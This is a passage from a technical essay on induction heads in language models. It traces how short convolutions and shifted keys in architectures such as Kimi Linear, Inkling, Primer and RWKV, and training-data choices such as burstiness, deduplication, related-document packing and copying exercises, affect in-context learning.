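| Baichuan's key shifting | α₁ | α₂ |
| Partial key offset, unshifted half | 1 | 0 |
| Partial key offset, shifted half | 0 | 1 |

A smeared key has one learned number per head, while a four-token convolution over a 128-channel key has 512. The extra weights let a head match more than one token at a time. For example, in the text X A B Y A C X A, the token A has been followed once by B and once by C, but X A has been followed only by B, so B is the better prediction.

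Suppose each token's query matches only its own key. In the first version below, the key weights are 0.2 and 0.8, as in the earlier smeared-key example, and the head searches for A with a strength of 10. In the second version, the key weights are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so each key is the sum of the two preceding tokens' keys. The queries also pass through a convolution, with weights 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the head searches for A and X together, with a strength of 5 each.

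| Position | Token | Smeared key: dot product | Attention | Wider convolution: dot product | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 0 | 0.0% | 0 | 0.0% |
| 2 | A | 2 | 0.1% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 3 | B | 8 | 49.8% | 10 | 96.7% |
| 4 | Y | 0 | 0.0% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 5 | A | 2 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.0% |
| 6 | C | 8 | 49.8% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 7 | X | 0 | 0.0% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 8 | A | 2 | 0.1% | 5 | 0.7% |

The smeared head can't distinguish between B and C. The head with the wider convolution attends almost entirely to B, using only one layer. These particular weights ignore word order, so A X would match just as well as X A. Each channel has its own weights, so a head can avoid this by shifting some channels by one place and others by two.

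### Kimi Linear

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hybrid model that uses 3 billion of its 48 billion parameters for each token. Seven of its 27 layers use full attention. The other 20 use Kimi Delta Attention, a kind of linear attention that stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size matrix for each head.

The simplest linear attention adds every new value to the matrix under its key and never removes anything. In an example from SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide by developers of software for running language models, such a layer stores 1 and later 4 under the same key, and returns 5 when asked for the value. The "delta rule" fixes this by looking up what the memory already holds under the key and storing only a correction:

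new answer = (1 − β) × old answer + β × new value

The layer calculates β, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. When β = 1, the answer becomes 4. Kimi Delta Attention also makes each channel of the memory fade at its own rate, which helps clear information that is no longer useful.

A memory like this normally stores each token's value under that token's own key. If the convolution moves A's key to B's position, the layer stores B under A and can perform induction on its own, much as Mamba did in the small recall models that Aryaman Arora and colleagues studied. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether Kimi Linear does this.

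Each Kimi Delta Attention layer applies separate convolutions to the queries, keys and values. It then passes the results through the Swish function, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. The keys therefore match the smeared-key formula only approximately. The full attention layers have no convolutions.

*Kimi Linear* gives two reasons for using short convolutions. They are good at capturing dependencies between nearby tokens, for which it cites Allen-Zhu's work on "Canon layers", and many recent architectures use them, for which it cites Mamba-2, *Zoology* and DeltaNet. The paper uses the word "induction" only in mathematical proofs, and its 126 references don't include H3 or either of Anthropic's two papers on induction heads.

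Moonshot also measured what the convolutions contribute. It trained several versions of a 16-layer model with the same amount of compute:

| Version | Training perplexity | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear design | 9.23 | 5.65 |
| Without convolutions | 9.29 | 5.70 |
| Without output gate | 9.25 | 5.67 |
| Full attention in every layer | 9.45 | 5.77 |

Removing the convolutions raised validation perplexity by 0.9%, or about 0.009 nats per token. The effect is small, and Moonshot reports no repeated runs that would show how much of it could be chance. Removing the convolution did far more damage in Baichuan-M1's small test model, perhaps because Kimi Delta Attention already does some of what a short convolution does. Its memory fades with time, so it favours recent tokens and tracks their order, and Zhang and colleagues describe its role as similar to that of a short convolution.

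An average over all tokens can also hide a larger effect on a few of them. If the whole 0.009-nat difference came from recall tokens, and these made up 6.4% of the text, as in *Zoology*, their average loss would be about 0.14 nats higher without the convolutions, making the correct token about 13% less likely. Moonshot does not report the loss on recall tokens separately, so it is unclear whether the convolutions help specifically with recall or slightly with all tokens.

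After 1.4 trillion tokens of training, the complete Kimi Linear model scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against 47.2 for a full-attention model trained in the same way. It averaged 54.5 against 52.2 on tests with long texts, and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. Kimi Linear replaces three quarters of the attention layers, so most of the improvement probably comes from the new memory rather than the short convolutions.

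### Inkling

In Kimi Linear, the convolutions help a kind of layer known to be weak at recall. Inkling instead uses standard softmax attention in all 66 layers, so its convolutions on keys and values are closer to Anthropic's experiment and Baichuan's design.

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling on 15 July 2026. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives its size as 975 billion parameters, with 41 billion active for each token. Each layer has four short convolutions, applied to the keys, the values, the output of the attention block and the output of the MLP block, for a total of 264 in the model. They add very little to its size. The two on the block outputs each have four weights for each of 6,144 channels, or about 3.2 million weights together across all layers.

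Inkling adds each convolution's input back to its output. With two tokens, the new key is therefore

*k̂*ⱼ = (1 + *w*₀) *k*ⱼ + *w*₁ *k*ⱼ₋₁

If all the weights are zero, this is ordinary attention. To get the smeared key from the example above, a head has to learn *w*₀ = −0.8 and *w*₁ = 0.8, which subtracts most of the current token's key. Inkling has no convolution directly on the queries. But the convolutions on a layer's outputs mix neighbouring tokens before the next layer computes its queries, so heads above the first layer can still search for two tokens at once.

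Most of Inkling's layers would be of limited use for long-distance induction. According to Raschka, 55 of them attend only to a window of 512 tokens, and the other 11 can attend to the whole text. In those 11, the learned preference for certain distances no longer applies beyond 1,024 tokens. This suits induction, because a head can search the more distant text for an earlier occurrence of a token by content alone.

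In its announcement, Thinking Machines Lab gives only a general reason for the convolutions. It lists them among several departures from the usual transformer design that it chose for "efficiency and long-context performance". Hugging Face, which hosts the model's weights, suggests in *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) that the convolutions handle local patterns so that the attention and MLP layers don't have to. ClassicLarry had justified the smear module in much the same way. This is a reason to replace previous-token heads, but it doesn't depend on knowing that induction heads use them.

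Raschka points out that Thinking Machines Lab has published no ablation of the convolutions, so how much they help Inkling is unknown. The released weights can still be examined, however. By Raschka's account of the architecture, the model has 968 sets of keys, 88 of them in layers that see the whole text. Counting how many sets ended up with the induction arrangement, as Xu and colleagues did for Baichuan's model, would give the first evidence of how a model of this size uses a shifted key.

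### Other open-weight models of 2026

Moonshot kept the short convolution when it scaled up Kimi Linear. The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention. The model's configuration file, quoted by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, sets the width of the short convolution to four. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026, still has all 69 of these layers. Moonshot changed only the other 24, replacing full attention with a kind that selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens.

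Moonshot estimates that K3 uses compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, Kimi K2. That figure combines the effects of the new attention layers, new connections between layers, a new arrangement of the MLPs, and better data and training methods, so it doesn't measure the effect of the convolution alone.

Other companies' models also use short convolutions, usually as part of a linear attention or state space layer. GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, uses Kimi Delta Attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses Gated DeltaNet, the design that gave Moonshot both the basic layer and its convolutions. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models contain Mamba-2 layers, which also have a short convolution. Developers who choose one of these layers get the convolution with it, so their use of it doesn't show that each of them tested it separately. Inkling is more unusual, and Raschka lists its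 short convolutions among the details he has seen less often in other models.

### Tests of the operation on its own

*Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) studied short convolutions more systematically, calling them Canon layers after the musical form. Like Inkling's convolutions, they cover four tokens and add the input back to the output, and a model can have them at up to four places in each layer. Allen-Zhu presents them as a way to pass information between neighbouring tokens without using attention. Previous-token heads also pass information between neighbouring tokens, but they use attention to do it.

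Allen-Zhu argues that ordinary comparisons between small models are unreliable because, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, differences between architectures are often no larger than the noise. The main experiments therefore use artificial tasks, each designed to measure one ability, such as following a chain of references or combining stored facts.

On these tasks, Canon layers roughly doubled the number of reasoning steps a transformer could handle. They also made transformers without position encoding perform as well as those with rotary encoding. This may be one reason Kimi K3 can do without position encoding, though Moonshot mostly credits the fading memory. Simple linear attention with Canon layers became competitive with Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. Mamba-2 lost much of its advantage over simpler linear attention when Allen-Zhu removed its built-in convolution.

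These results are good evidence that the convolution itself is useful and accounts for some of the success of more complicated designs. They are weaker evidence that it helps by making induction easier. Following a chain of references resembles the multi-hop induction task, on which Xu and colleagues saw a similar benefit from shifting. But position encoding has little to do with induction in particular, and knowing the order of nearby words can improve a model in many ways.

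*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. Gu and Dao also worked on this version, and the team found that it no longer needs a short convolution under certain conditions. The first condition is a new rule for updating the memory:

*h*ₜ = αₜ *h*ₜ₋₁ + βₜ *B*ₜ₋₁ *x*ₜ₋₁ + γₜ *B*ₜ *x*ₜ

Here *h* is the memory, *B* acts as a key and *x* as a value. Earlier versions had no middle term. The second condition is a set of learned constants added to *B* and to the matching query. With both conditions met, restoring the convolution did not improve perplexity.

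The last two terms are still a kind of convolution, since they are a weighted sum over two neighbouring tokens. But this sum keeps each key with its own value, so unlike a shifted key, it can't store B under A. If a model can swap one kind of mixing for the other without performing worse, then shifting keys past their values was probably not the convolution's main contribution to ordinary text prediction. Alternatively, the model may still perform induction using two layers, as Aryaman Arora and colleagues saw in a Mamba without its convolution on one of their tasks. We can't tell from perplexity alone which explanation is right.

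### Where the operation came from

Two engineers' solutions predate any account of induction heads. Bo Peng, the independent developer whose 2020 code came up in the speedrun discussion, went on to use the idea, under the name "token shift", in RWKV, a family of language models that need no attention. In RWKV each channel learns its own mix:

*x̂*ₜ = μ *x*ₜ + (1 − μ) *x*ₜ₋₁

Token shift is the smeared-key rule with a separate weight for every channel, applied to a layer's input before the layer computes keys and values. Keys and values each have their own μ, so a layer can take its keys mainly from the previous token and its values mainly from the current one. In *Eagle and Finch*, Peng, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) cite Elhage and colleagues and explain that token shift lets a single layer form induction heads. The technique was about four years old by then, so the explanation came after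 the fact.

The other early solution came from a computer search at Google, described in *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues) in September 2021, three months before Anthropic first described induction heads. A program made random changes to a transformer and kept those that trained more efficiently. One of the two most useful changes was a convolution over three tokens, applied to queries, keys and values after the model computes them. Primer's attention therefore contained the smeared key as a special case six months before Anthropic published the formula. A Primer model with 500 million parameters needed about a quarter of the compute of a comparable transformer to reach the same quality. That saving includes the effect of the other main change, to the MLP, so the convolution alone must have saved less.

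The search kept the convolution only because it lowered the loss, so nobody needed to understand induction heads to find the operation or see that it was useful.

Induction-head research did influence a separate line of development, from H3's shift to Mamba's short convolution. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) then added convolutions to DeltaNet's queries, keys and values in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*. They cited other recent models as justification and noted that a short convolution can do everything H3's shift does. Gated DeltaNet inherited the convolutions from DeltaNet, and Kimi Delta Attention inherited them from Gated DeltaNet.

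A documented path leads from Olsson and colleagues to the largest open-weight models, but the connection weakens at each step. Fu and colleagues credited their research, but Gu and Dao connected the induction task with Mamba's selection mechanism, not its convolution. DeltaNet's designers mentioned H3 only as a special case of something already common. By the time of *Kimi Linear*, the convolution was a standard part that needed little explanation.

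Induction-head research may have influenced Kimi Linear more through the tests used to evaluate it. *Kimi Linear* compares small models on multi-query associative recall, the task from *Zoology*, and describes success on it as closely related to success in language modeling. Kimi Delta Attention learned the task faster than Gated DeltaNet, and Mamba-2 failed it. Designers who judge their models this way will tend to keep any part that helps with recall, even if they don't know why it was first added. But this test compared ways of updating the memory, and Moonshot reports no results on it for a model without the convolution.

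Induction-head research is one source of the convolution in Kimi Linear and K3, but probably not a necessary one. Without H3, designers of linear attention could have taken the same operation from Primer or RWKV. H3 may have led them to adopt it sooner by giving them a specific reason to expect that a shift would fix poor recall.

The origin of Inkling's convolutions is harder to trace because Thinking Machines Lab names no source for them. Their placement on the keys and values of softmax attention resembles both Primer, which owed nothing to induction heads, and Baichuan-M1, which drew on them directly. Adding each convolution's input to its output and using convolutions in four places in each layer look more like Canon layers. Without a stated reason for the design, Inkling can't be counted as a documented use of the discovery, even though any of its heads could learn Anthropic's formula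 exactly.

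## Training data that favours in-context learning

A shifted key or a short convolution makes induction easier for a model to perform, but a model forms induction heads only if looking back through the context helps it predict its training data. A developer could therefore change the data instead of the architecture. In May 2022, researchers at DeepMind published experiments on which kinds of data make in-context learning appear, and Anthropic published experiments on how repeated data damages it.

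### Labels to look up or memorise

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by a number as its label, and then a ninth image whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training. If the ninth image showed a character that had already appeared in the sequence, the model could find the earlier image and copy the number after it, as an induction head would, or it could memorise which number belongs to which character.

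The team tested these abilities separately. To test in-context learning, they showed the model four examples each of two new kinds of character and randomly labelled one kind 0 and the other 1. The model couldn't answer from memory, and guessing would score 50%. To test memorisation, they used familiar characters but left the ninth character's class out of the context, so the model had to rely on its weights.

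They then varied three properties of the training data, starting with burstiness, the tendency of items to occur in clusters. The name "Dursley", for example, is rare in English but common in *Harry Potter*. In a bursty training sequence, the ninth character's class had appeared three times among the first eight. A second class also appeared three times, so the model couldn't succeed by giving the most common label. The other sequences contained randomly chosen images.

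The second property was the number of classes, which the team varied from 100 to 1,600 and then raised to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images. The more classes there are, the rarer each one is. The third was how skewed the class frequencies were. In a Zipfian distribution, the class at rank *x* has a probability proportional to 1/*x*^α. With 12,800 classes, the ten most common make up 0.08% of all draws at α = 0, 29% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow a Zipfian distribution with α = 1.

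| Training data | In-context learning | Memorised labels |
|---|---|---|
| Few bursty sequences | Weak | Strong |
| Mostly bursty, 100 classes | Weak | Strong |
| Mostly bursty, 1,600 or more equally common classes | Strong | Weak |
| Mostly bursty, 12,800 classes, α = 1 | Strong | Strong for the ten most common classes only |
| Mostly bursty, 12,800 classes, much higher α | Weak | Mainly the most common classes |

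In-context learning needed both burstiness and many classes. Only the skewed data at about α = 1 produced both in-context learning and memorisation in one model, and even then the model never memorised the rarer classes. More varied images within each class also favoured in-context learning, which surprised the team. The variation made characters harder to recognise, which hindered memorisation more than it hindered copying.

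Architecture mattered too. Recurrent networks, an older design without attention, never beat chance on the in-context test, even with the same number of parameters and the same data as the transformers.

Chan and colleagues cite neither of Anthropic's papers on induction heads. They started from known statistics of language and earlier research on few-shot learning, so their work developed in parallel with Anthropic's. It gave developers of language models little to change in their training data, because ordinary text is already bursty and skewed. Their practical suggestion was for other fields, where engineers often rebalance a dataset to make every class equally common, which may remove the conditions for in-context learning.

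### In-context learning can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports the same kind of experiment run for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning appeared and then slowly faded as the model memorised the labels, while the training loss kept falling. It faded even though every training sequence was bursty and the model could therefore have solved the task by copying alone.

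Making the model deeper had no consistent effect. In-context learning also faded when token vectors from Meta's Llama models replaced the images. More classes slowed the decline. A skew of α = 1 delayed both the rise and the decline of in-context learning, which never appeared at α = 2.

Singh and colleagues suggest that memorisation eventually replaces in-context learning because attention always gives a little weight to the wrong positions, so copying never gives an answer full probability. They also found signs that the two mechanisms compete for space in the model's vectors, since in-context learning faded more slowly in wider models. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, prevented the fading for as long as they trained the model, but the model then memorised little or nothing.

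This could matter for small language models, which developers often train for much longer than would be efficient for a larger one, because small models are cheaper to run. A developer who watched only the loss would not notice that in-context learning was fading. However, Singh and colleagues did not test language models. Text has many rare items, which slowed the decline in their experiments, and it keeps introducing names and phrases that a model has had no chance to memorise. Singh and colleagues add that weight decay, which also penalises large weights, had already been found to help language models, mostly late in training. Developers therefore had a reason to use this safeguard before anyone had described the fading.

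### The induction head in a smaller model

Chan and colleagues had not examined how their models copied labels. In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, Reddy (2023) reproduced their main results in a model with only two attention layers, each with one head, followed by a small classifier. Random vectors replaced the images. In-context learning appeared abruptly, just as the first head began attending to the previous token and the second to the correct label. Together, these two attention patterns make an induction head.

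Reddy then replaced the two attention layers with a formula that had two adjustable numbers. One set how strongly each token attended to its predecessor, and the other set how strongly the final item attended to a label that followed a matching item. With the classifier attached, this model responded to burstiness, the number of classes, variation and skew as the full model did. This is strong evidence that, at least in the small model, the data affected in-context learning through the induction head.

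Reddy explains the effects as a race between memorisation and copying. Having many classes slows memorisation, and burstiness speeds up copying. Once either method brings the loss close to zero, learning the other can reduce it only slightly. With a skew of α = 1, the model memorises the common classes early, but the rare ones still cause enough loss for it to learn copying too.

Having an easier step to learn first also helped the model learn to copy. There were 32 possible labels but only eight in each context, so before the induction head formed, the model learned to guess one of those eight. When Reddy cut the total to eight labels, guessing this way no longer helped, and only two of six runs learned to copy. In-context learning did not fade in any of Reddy's simulations. Reddy suggests that it faded in Singh and colleagues' model because that model was much larger and trained on a finite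 set of images, which it could slowly memorise.

### When induction heads form, and whether they do

Aoyama and colleagues carried this question over to ordinary text. They found that the timing depends on two training settings, while the statistics of the data determine whether induction heads form at all. The number of training steps before they appear is approximately

*U* = e^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

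where *B* is the number of sequences in each step and *C* is their length in tokens. Doubling *B* cuts the number of steps by about 23%. But each step then contains twice as much text, so the model has read about 55% more tokens by the time induction heads form. Whether a larger batch makes them form "earlier" therefore depends on whether one counts steps or tokens.

In this formula, longer sequences reduce the number of steps. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved that in a highly simplified model, the time needed grows with the square of the context length. The two results are compatible because a longer context in the paper's task only adds wrong answers to search through, whereas longer real text also contains more repetition to learn from.

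To find out what the data must contain, Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text based on the word-pair statistics of web pages and controlled two properties. Frequency is how often a token A comes up again after an earlier A B. Reliability is how often B then follows. They trained 60 small models on different combinations and found a fairly sharp boundary, which they fitted as

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

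Induction heads form above this line and mostly don't below it. Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 50%, but not at a frequency of 50% and a reliability of 10%, although both datasets had the same number of repeated pairs. Copying is of little use to a model if the earlier pair is usually a bad guide to what comes next.

In further tests, a Zipfian distribution made a difference only near the boundary. Skew may matter less for forming induction heads than Chan and colleagues' results suggest, although Chan and colleagues used a different task. Aoyama and colleagues think their findings could help developers choose datasets. But ordinary text produces induction heads unless the context is extremely short (16 tokens or fewer in their experiments), so language-model developers seldom need to do anything to cross the boundary.

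### Anthropic's repeated-data study

Burstiness is repetition within one context, and it rewards a model for using earlier parts of that context. Repeating a document over the course of training has a different effect, because the model can memorize the text and no longer needs the context to predict it. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues measured the damage from this kind of repetition in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022). The team included Olsson, Elhage and several others who had worked on induction heads.

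Each model trained on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiment, 90 billion came from text that the model saw only once, and the other 10 billion were repeats of a smaller random sample. The sample could be 1 billion tokens repeated 10 times, 100 million repeated 100 times, or 10 million repeated 1,000 times.

For a model with 800 million parameters, repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times did the most harm. The model's loss on new text rose nearly to that of a model with 340 million parameters trained without the repeats. Leaving out the repeats, which made up a tenth of the training data, would have done much less damage.

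Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the middle of the range is worst because of what memorisation costs. A large sample repeated a few times is too much to memorise, and a tiny one takes up little of the model's capacity. In between, the model can memorise the sample, but only by giving up much of what it would otherwise use for general prediction. A rough calculation shows why training would favour this. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token and one half its size about 2.2. If the larger model memorises the repeated tenth perfectly and becomes as bad as the smaller one on everything else, its average loss is

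0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly better than 2.0, so the training loss improves while the model gets worse at everything its developers care about.

Larger models needed fewer repeats to reach their worst performance. The team extrapolated from these results and predicted that seeing text just twice would noticeably harm models the size of GPT-3, with hundreds of billions of parameters. They cautioned that such models usually train on more than 100 billion tokens, which should reduce the damage.

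Repeated training data harmed copying much more than general prediction. The team measured copying with the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times. When repeats made up 3% of the training data and the number of repeats was the most harmful one, models predicted new text like models at most 1.15 times smaller, but copied like models up to three times smaller. On prefix matching, the attention test for induction heads, they performed like models about 1.5 times smaller on average, though the paper also gives a figure of two. This extra damage to prefix matching appeared only when a fairly small share of the data was repeated.

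Training on repeated data could make a model much worse at copying. At the second "Dursley", a two-layer model trained without repeated data gave "ley" a probability of 92%, while the model trained with it gave 10%. In "unDursleyish", the probabilities were 68% and 0.4%.

Hernandez and colleagues see this as further evidence that induction heads are responsible for in-context learning, because the two declined together. But one-layer models, which have no induction heads, also became much worse at copying names, and I would give more weight to that result. On the last three occurrences of "Potters", the undamaged one-layer model gave the correct ending a probability of more than 97%, and the damaged one less than 4%. Memorisation seems to harm copying whichever mechanism a model uses. The team also examined a two-layer model to see whether its induction head had become weaker or other heads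 were interfering with it, and found no clear answer.

The study has other limits. The repeated text was a random sample, whereas developers usually repeat text they consider especially good, such as Wikipedia. The team measured loss, not performance on practical tasks, and did not try weight decay or other regularisation. Repetition is also not always harmful. In one experiment in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), small models trained on only 100 million unique tokens did best after 59 passes through them. Developers without plenty of fresh text may therefore do better to repeat what they have.

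### Why developers remove duplicates

Hernandez and colleagues' results are a good argument for deduplication, the removal of repeated documents and passages from training data, but developers were already doing it. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) made the case in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, five months before Anthropic first described induction heads. They found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a collection of web text. Models trained on such datasets copied over 1% of their unprompted output word for word from the training data. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy. Deduplication also reduced the overlap between training and test data, because such overlap inflates a model's test scores.

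*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (February 2022) confirmed that models memorise less when trained on deduplicated data. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (April 2022), the report on an open model, stated that almost every larger language model with publicly described data preparation used some form of deduplication, including one that Anthropic had described in 2021. Deduplication was therefore standard a month before Hernandez and colleagues published their repeated-data study, which itself cites Lee and colleagues on the harm that duplicates do.

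People do give the study as one reason for deduplication. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites it for the claim that duplicates can make training unstable and cause overfitting. The survey's discussion of deduplication doesn't mention induction heads, and a developer can act on the result without knowing about them. The study's analysis of induction heads explains the result after the fact.

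### Putting related documents together

Most documents are shorter than a model's context, so developers usually join several at random to fill it. In *In-context Pretraining* (2023), Shi, Min and colleagues, mostly at Meta, joined related documents instead. They converted each document to a vector and searched for its ten nearest neighbours. They then found a path that passed from neighbour to neighbour and visited every document once, and cut it into training sequences of 8,192 tokens.

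This is the nearest large-scale equivalent of making Chan and colleagues' data more bursty. A name that is rare on the web will often appear in several related documents, so earlier text becomes more useful for predicting what follows. The team trained models with 0.3 to 7 billion parameters on 306 billion tokens, using the same text and number of steps for each ordering.

| Test | Random order | Related documents together |
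|---|---|---|
| Classification with 32 examples in the prompt | 66.0 | 71.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 37.6 | 43.2 |
| Questions where the text contradicts common knowledge | 39.6 | 45.8 |
| TriviaQA with retrieved documents | 48.1 | 51.6 |
| TriviaQA from memory | 49.3 | 48.0 |

The model trained with related documents did better whenever the answer depended on the context, and slightly worse when it had to answer TriviaQA's trivia questions from memory. Shi and colleagues suggest that it memorises less, which would fit the trade-off that Chan and colleagues found. Searching for related documents added little computation, taking six hours on 32 graphics processors, compared with nine days on 128 to train the largest model.

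Two other results show that repetition across training has to be distinguished from repetition within a context. When the team put each document next to its neighbours, popular documents appeared in many sequences, and the classification score fell to 61.8, below that of random order. Near-duplicates within a single context were also harmful. Removing them lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's perplexity on Wikipedia from 8.3 to 7.3. The team argues that a model can merely copy a near-duplicate, which makes training unstable. With too many near-duplicates, a model may learn little besides copying.

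Shi and colleagues argue for their method on the grounds that unrelated documents don't help to predict the next one and so waste computation. They cite earlier attempts to train on related documents, including one from 2020 that grouped articles by date, but not Anthropic's papers on induction heads or repeated data, or Chan and colleagues' experiment. The method therefore counts as independent invention. It is also unclear whether induction heads produced the gains, because the team measured task scores and not attention patterns, and few-shot classification probably depends more on function-vector heads than on induction heads.

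### Code in the training mix

Computer code is full of names that recur within a file, often followed by the same symbols. By Aoyama and colleagues' measures, it should be good material for forming induction heads. But the large amounts of code in many training mixes are weak evidence that developers are applying this research. Developers have an obvious reason to include code, since people want models to write it. Ordinary text is also enough to form induction heads early in training, so a model doesn't need code to form them. A developer who wanted more repeated pairs could also add synthetic copying exercises.

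None of the researchers who studied burstiness, emergence or repeated data recommended a code-heavy mix based on their experiments. Hernandez and colleagues trained models on Python only to check whether repetition was as harmful there. It was, though the pattern was noisier, perhaps because programmers copy so much code from one another that the supposedly unique half of the data also contained repeats. Shi and colleagues suggest joining the files of a code repository into one long document because the files are related. They give the same reason for grouping web pages, and it doesn't depend on induction heads.

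## Adding copying exercises to pretraining data

Models already form induction heads when trained on ordinary text, but a developer might hope that adding pure copying exercises would produce them sooner or make them better. Mohammed Sabry and Anya Belz of Dublin City University tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, published in 2025 and revised in 2026. Their method, Bi-Induct, mixes short copying exercises into natural text during pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They chose copying because it exercises the induction mechanism directly and resembles the burstiness that Chan and colleagues had linked to in-context learning.

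### How Bi-Induct works

Each exercise is a span of random tokens, a space, and then the same tokens again, in either forward or backward order. In the forward version, A B C D E is followed by A B C D E, so an induction head can predict almost all of the second copy. In the backward version, the second copy is E D C B A, which calls for a head that copies the token *before* the earlier occurrence. The backward version serves as a control because it has as much repetition, but ordinary induction doesn't help with it. A third version picks a direction at random for each exercise.

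Sabry and Belz tried spans of 5, 20 and 500 tokens in their smallest model and settled on 20 as the best compromise between few-shot performance and perplexity. They put most of the exercises early in training to help trigger the phase change. Before each natural example, the training program inserts an exercise with probability

*m*(*t*) = *m*₀ (1 − *t*/*T*)

where *t* is the number of natural tokens so far and *T* is the total for the run. With *m*₀ = 0.5, the probability falls steadily from 50% to zero and averages 25%, so one natural example in four comes with an exercise. An exercise has 20 + 1 + 20 = 41 tokens. If every natural example fills the model's limit of 1,024 tokens, the exercises make up

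0.25 × 41 / (1,024 + 0.25 × 41) ≈ 1%

of all tokens. The share is higher if many examples are shorter.

### Results at matched compute

The models had 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. At each size, every version trained for the same number of steps on sequences of the same length, so the exercises replaced natural text instead of adding to it. The figures are averages over three runs.

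| | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark average, natural text only | 22.7 | 23.6 | 24.2 |
| Benchmark average, best Bi-Induct version | 22.5 | 23.9 | 24.3 |
| Perplexity, natural text only | 21.8 | 16.0 | 14.1 |
| Perplexity, forward exercises | 25.8 | 17.9 | 14.9 |

The benchmark average covers 14 standard few-shot tests, and the differences are within the noise. The table also favors Bi-Induct, because it uses the best of Bi-Induct's three versions at each size. Models this small probably score little better than chance on some of the harder tests, so a real difference in either direction could fail to show up in the averages.

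Sabry and Belz also tested the models on 19 function-style tasks, such as capitalising a word or giving the next item in a series. The models had to work out each rule from ten examples in the prompt. Bi-Induct made little difference at the two smaller sizes, but at 1 billion parameters the model trained only on natural text was clearly the best. It stayed ahead when they gave only one example, shuffled the labels or marked the answers more leniently.

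Models trained with the exercises had worse perplexity on natural text at every size, though the penalty shrank from 18% to 6% as the models grew. Even 6% is surprisingly large if the exercises replaced only 1% of the tokens. The exercises may have displaced more text than their length suggests, since Sabry and Belz chose not to save space by packing them tightly alongside natural text. If each exercise had taken up a whole sequence, the models would have seen a fifth less natural text. Sabry and Belz acknowledge that lost text may account for some of the harm.

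### Why more induction activity did not mean more reliance

To measure induction activity, Sabry and Belz gave every head a copying score and selected the top 2% in each layer, which is one head in layers of 12 to 24 heads. In the smallest models, the number of selected heads with a positive score rose from three to five with Bi-Induct, and in the middle size from seven to eight. The activity also began two or three layers closer to the input. At 1 billion parameters, the number fell from 12 with natural text alone to six with forward exercises. Their claim that Bi-Induct reliably increases induction activity therefore holds only for the two smaller sizes. They scored the heads only at the end of training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the exercises made induction heads form sooner.

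They then removed the selected heads and measured the relative change in the average score on the function-style tasks.

| Training data | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6% | −14.6% | −19.5% |
| Forward exercises | −4.9% | −10.3% | −14.5% |
| Backward exercises | −5.3% | −8.3% | −12.9% |
| Both directions | −19.2% | −12.5% | −8.7% |

At every size, scores fell most for the models trained only on natural text. Removing the same number of random heads usually lowered scores much less, although it raised the smallest natural-text model's score by 17%, which shows how noisy these measurements are.

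Sabry and Belz think the exercises get several heads to copy early in training, and that these heads later back one another up, while natural text concentrates copying in a few heads. This is plausible, since weaker induction heads also compensated for the loss of the strongest one in Singh and colleagues' small models. But if copying is spread over more heads, removing one per layer will do less damage even when the model relies on copying just as much. Removing all the induction heads would be a fairer test of how much the model needs them.

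The exercises may also teach a poor version of the skill. Because every span has 20 tokens, the token to copy is always 20 places back, and a head could learn to copy from that distance without matching any tokens. In natural text the distance varies, and the earlier continuation is often wrong, so a model must also learn when to copy. Varying the length of the spans would remove the shortcut, and using real phrases might help the model learn when to copy.

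Other evidence suggests that the number of induction heads is a poor guide to what a model can do. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a built-in copying component. They copied random sequences better than ordinary models did, but on 128-token sequences they had only four induction heads, while the ordinary models had 13 to 15.

### Finding the data that builds induction heads

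Instead of inventing exercises, one can look for the natural examples that already strengthen induction heads and supply more of them. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated the influence of each training example *z* on a chosen head as

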